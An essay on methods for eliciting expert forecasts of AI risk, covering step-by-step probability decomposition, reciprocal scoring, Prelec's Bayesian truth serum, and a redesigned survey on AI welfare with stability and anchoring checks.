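Experts may find it easier to judge the steps leading to a catastrophe than the catastrophe itself. If a disaster requires events A, B and C in turn, then

chance of disaster = P(A) × P(B if A happens) × P(C if A and B happen)

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) focuses on the chance that a criminal group succeeds in developing and using malware, one step in a model of cybercrime. Experts saw the hardest hacking task that an imaginary AI model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with the model's help. They then repeated the estimate for models that could solve harder tasks. This links their estimates to the hardest task a model can solve, which evaluators can measure.

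In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the risk that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Breaking an estimate into steps can change the total. People may forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened, and so judge it less likely than they should. The more steps there are, the more this error can build up. If Carlsmith had made each of his probabilities a tenth smaller, his total would have fallen by nearly half, to 2.7%.

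Listing many separate routes to disaster can inflate the total probability, because people may give each route enough probability to make it seem worth listing. If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion, because the risks are probably correlated and they didn't ask experts for the total. Asking would have shown whether the experts' own estimates were anywhere near 85%.

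Breaking a question into steps doesn't necessarily reduce noise. If the errors in six steps are independent, multiplying the six answers gives a steadier result than asking directly only when the typical percentage error in each step is less than about 41% of that in the direct answer. Researchers could test a breakdown by randomly assigning a third of experts to answer the whole question, a third to answer the six steps, and a third to answer a different set of steps. Experts who answer in steps should also see the overall answer their steps imply and have a chance to revise it.

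### Predicting the other panel

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. The method's designers recommend dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups and paying each forecaster more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and judge well, her best guess at their answer should also be her best guess at the truth.

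Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions that would soon have answers, such as the number of new COVID-19 cases on a date a few weeks away. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. Prizes went to the people in the first group who came closest to the real outcome, and to those in the second who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

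On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. On a second measure, which also scored people's ranges, the group competing to predict the outcome did slightly better than the group predicting the panel.

This is encouraging, but the superforecasters in the experiment were competing to predict the real outcome, so anyone trying to match them had a good reason to look for the truth. Forecasting extinction is harder because, in a tournament about the year 2100, the groups predict each other's forecasts and neither will be scored on the outcome.

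Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could then settle on almost any number. If three people win a prize only when they agree, they can all answer zero without doing any work, and none of them gains by changing their answer alone. One forecaster who is known to work hard can prevent this, but only if everyone who does the work expects others to reach the same answer. That condition looks doubtful for AI risk because people disagree about it so much.

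Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters may also leave out private information if they think the other group lacks it, and friends in different groups could collude. Large teams that share information and keep their membership anonymous reduce these problems, but are harder to run. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* still recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

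### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring gives people with rare opinions a reason to hide them. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, that is supposed to avoid this. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people will choose each option. Someone who chose option k then receives

score = ln(xₖ / gₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

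Here xⱼ is the share of people who chose option j, yⱼ is the share that this person predicted, and gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for option k. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 people say whether any AI system will be able to suffer by 2035. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 50% of the group will say yes. The other sixty say no, and each predicts 20%. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.5^0.4 × 0.2^0.6, or 29%.

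| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 29% | 66% |
| Score for the answer | +0.33 | −0.10 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.31 | −0.20 |

"Yes" scores higher even though most people said no, because it was more common than predicted. The scores are meant to encourage honesty before anyone knows the result, and a higher score doesn't make an answer true. A person who believes the answer is yes expects half the group to agree. She assumes that people who disagree will predict a smaller share, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. A person who believes the answer is no can reason the same way about "no". Both therefore expect an honest answer to score higher, though only one of them will be right.

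Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. In one experiment, people paid a flat amount claimed to recognise 24% of the invented items, while those paid according to their Bayesian truth serum scores claimed to recognise 13%. When everyone also got 25 cents for each item they claimed to recognise, the figures were 55% and 16%. Pickard found that the method also improved honesty in large online surveys.

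The method might therefore lead fewer people to state opinions on laws that don't exist. But these experiments tested honesty and don't show whether people would give the same answers a month later. The method requires a prediction for every answer, prize money, and respondents who trust a formula that few of them will understand.

Prelec's proof assumes a large sample of people who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and expect others to answer honestly. People who give the same answer should therefore make the same prediction about how others will answer. Weaver and Prelec say that real data are unlikely to satisfy the proof's assumptions, but the method still worked in their experiments.

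Questions about AI welfare may violate these assumptions more seriously. Someone who believes that chatbots already suffer may expect only 5% of people to share that view. If she thinks others will predict 15%, she should expect "yes" to be less common than predicted, and could raise her expected score by lying. People who have never thought about the subject have no opinion to report. Two people who understand "suffer" differently may give the same answer while believing different things, so neither can infer much about the other's view from their own.

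### Redesigning "AI welfare should be an EA priority"

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. The EA Forum's slider combined a forecast, a moral judgement and a spending decision, so it couldn't separate these. Three questions could:

1. What is the chance that, by the end of 2035, at least one AI system will have experiences that feel bad to it? (0% to 100%)
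2. Suppose an AI system does have such experiences. How much does an hour of its suffering matter, compared with an hour of equally intense human suffering? (not at all, about a hundredth as much, about a tenth, about half, the same, more)
3. Of every $100 that effective altruist donors could give to any cause next year, how many dollars should go to work on AI welfare? ($0 to $100)

The first question covers only harms that an AI system could feel, so people who think that frustrating a system's goals could harm it even if it felt nothing would need another question. Each question offers "no opinion", and respondents also say how sure they are, how important the subject is to them, and whether they have thought about it for more than an hour. The third question covers only money, and none of the questions mentions the 5% in the Forum's original footnote.

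Separate answers distinguish people whom the slider might put in the same place. One user might answer 60%, "about a tenth" and $3, while another answers 6%, "the same" and $3. Proof that an AI system was suffering would raise the first user's 60% and the second user's 6% to 100%, a much larger change for the second. A third user might answer 60%, "the same" and $0 because she thinks nobody yet knows how to spend the money well, so an analyst can't calculate the budget answer from the other two.

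Suppose 400 people take part. A random half answer the first question as written, and the others give the chance that *no* AI system will have such experiences. The two groups' averages should add up to roughly 100%. Separately, a random half answer the budget question first, and the rest answer it last. Three weeks later, the organisers send 200 randomly chosen participants the same version they answered before, without their earlier answers filled in.

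The organisers should decide in advance which results would count as unstable:

- The two wordings of the first question give averages more than 10 points apart. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than six.
- The median budget answer is above $5 in one order and below $5 in the other.
- People's first and second answers to a question correlate at less than 0.65, which is about the typical reliability of an attitude question in the General Social Survey.

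These limits are judgement calls, but setting them beforehand makes it harder to excuse a bad result. For example, the average answer to the first question might be 32%, while people who get the reversed version might put the chance of no such system at 50%, which implies a 50% chance that there will be one. If people's answers also correlated at 0.75 over three weeks, individuals would be fairly consistent, but the 18-point gap between the two versions would still count as unstable. The organisers should then report both figures rather than only their average of 41%.

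Suppose answers about moral weight correlate at only 0.5. Those answers also count as unstable, so the organisers should not make much of the share who chose any one option. Suppose the median budget answer is $2 in one order and $3 in the other, with a correlation of 0.8. Those answers count as stable, and the organisers could say with some confidence that most participants want less than 5% of the money to go to AI welfare, though they couldn't say the same of Forum users who chose not to take part.

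This would take each person several minutes instead of a few seconds, and the organisers would have to follow up with people to get second answers. They could still use the slider to start discussions.

### Steady answers that are wrong

A question can pass all these tests and still mislead. Suppose the organisers had kept the 5% footnote, and people whose answers would otherwise have averaged 1% moved halfway towards 5%. The average would be 3%, and would be the same three weeks later or in a new sample. People would also appear to agree more, because they had all moved towards the same number.

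According to Welsh and Begg, neither a larger sample nor making people aware of anchoring helps to prevent it. Survey organisers could detect anchoring by showing random groups different figures, such as 1% and 20%, and checking whether the group shown the higher figure gives higher answers.

A shared briefing can bias an expert panel as well as a deliberative poll. Hemming and colleagues advise giving experts background material only after their first estimates, because they may anchor on figures in it. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version of the IDEA protocol in which experts receive the full risk model and other background information before they estimate anything. Experts do need some briefing beforehand to know what they are estimating.

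The Delphi study had a different problem when it asked about AI welfare. Its scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and loss of privacy, but not harm to AI systems, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights to AI. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. When rating who was responsible for addressing the risk, some experts were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans.

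Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts and warn against taking the low scores as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant. More rounds with the same scale might have made the ratings more stable, but the ratings still would not have measured how much experts thought AI systems could be harmed.
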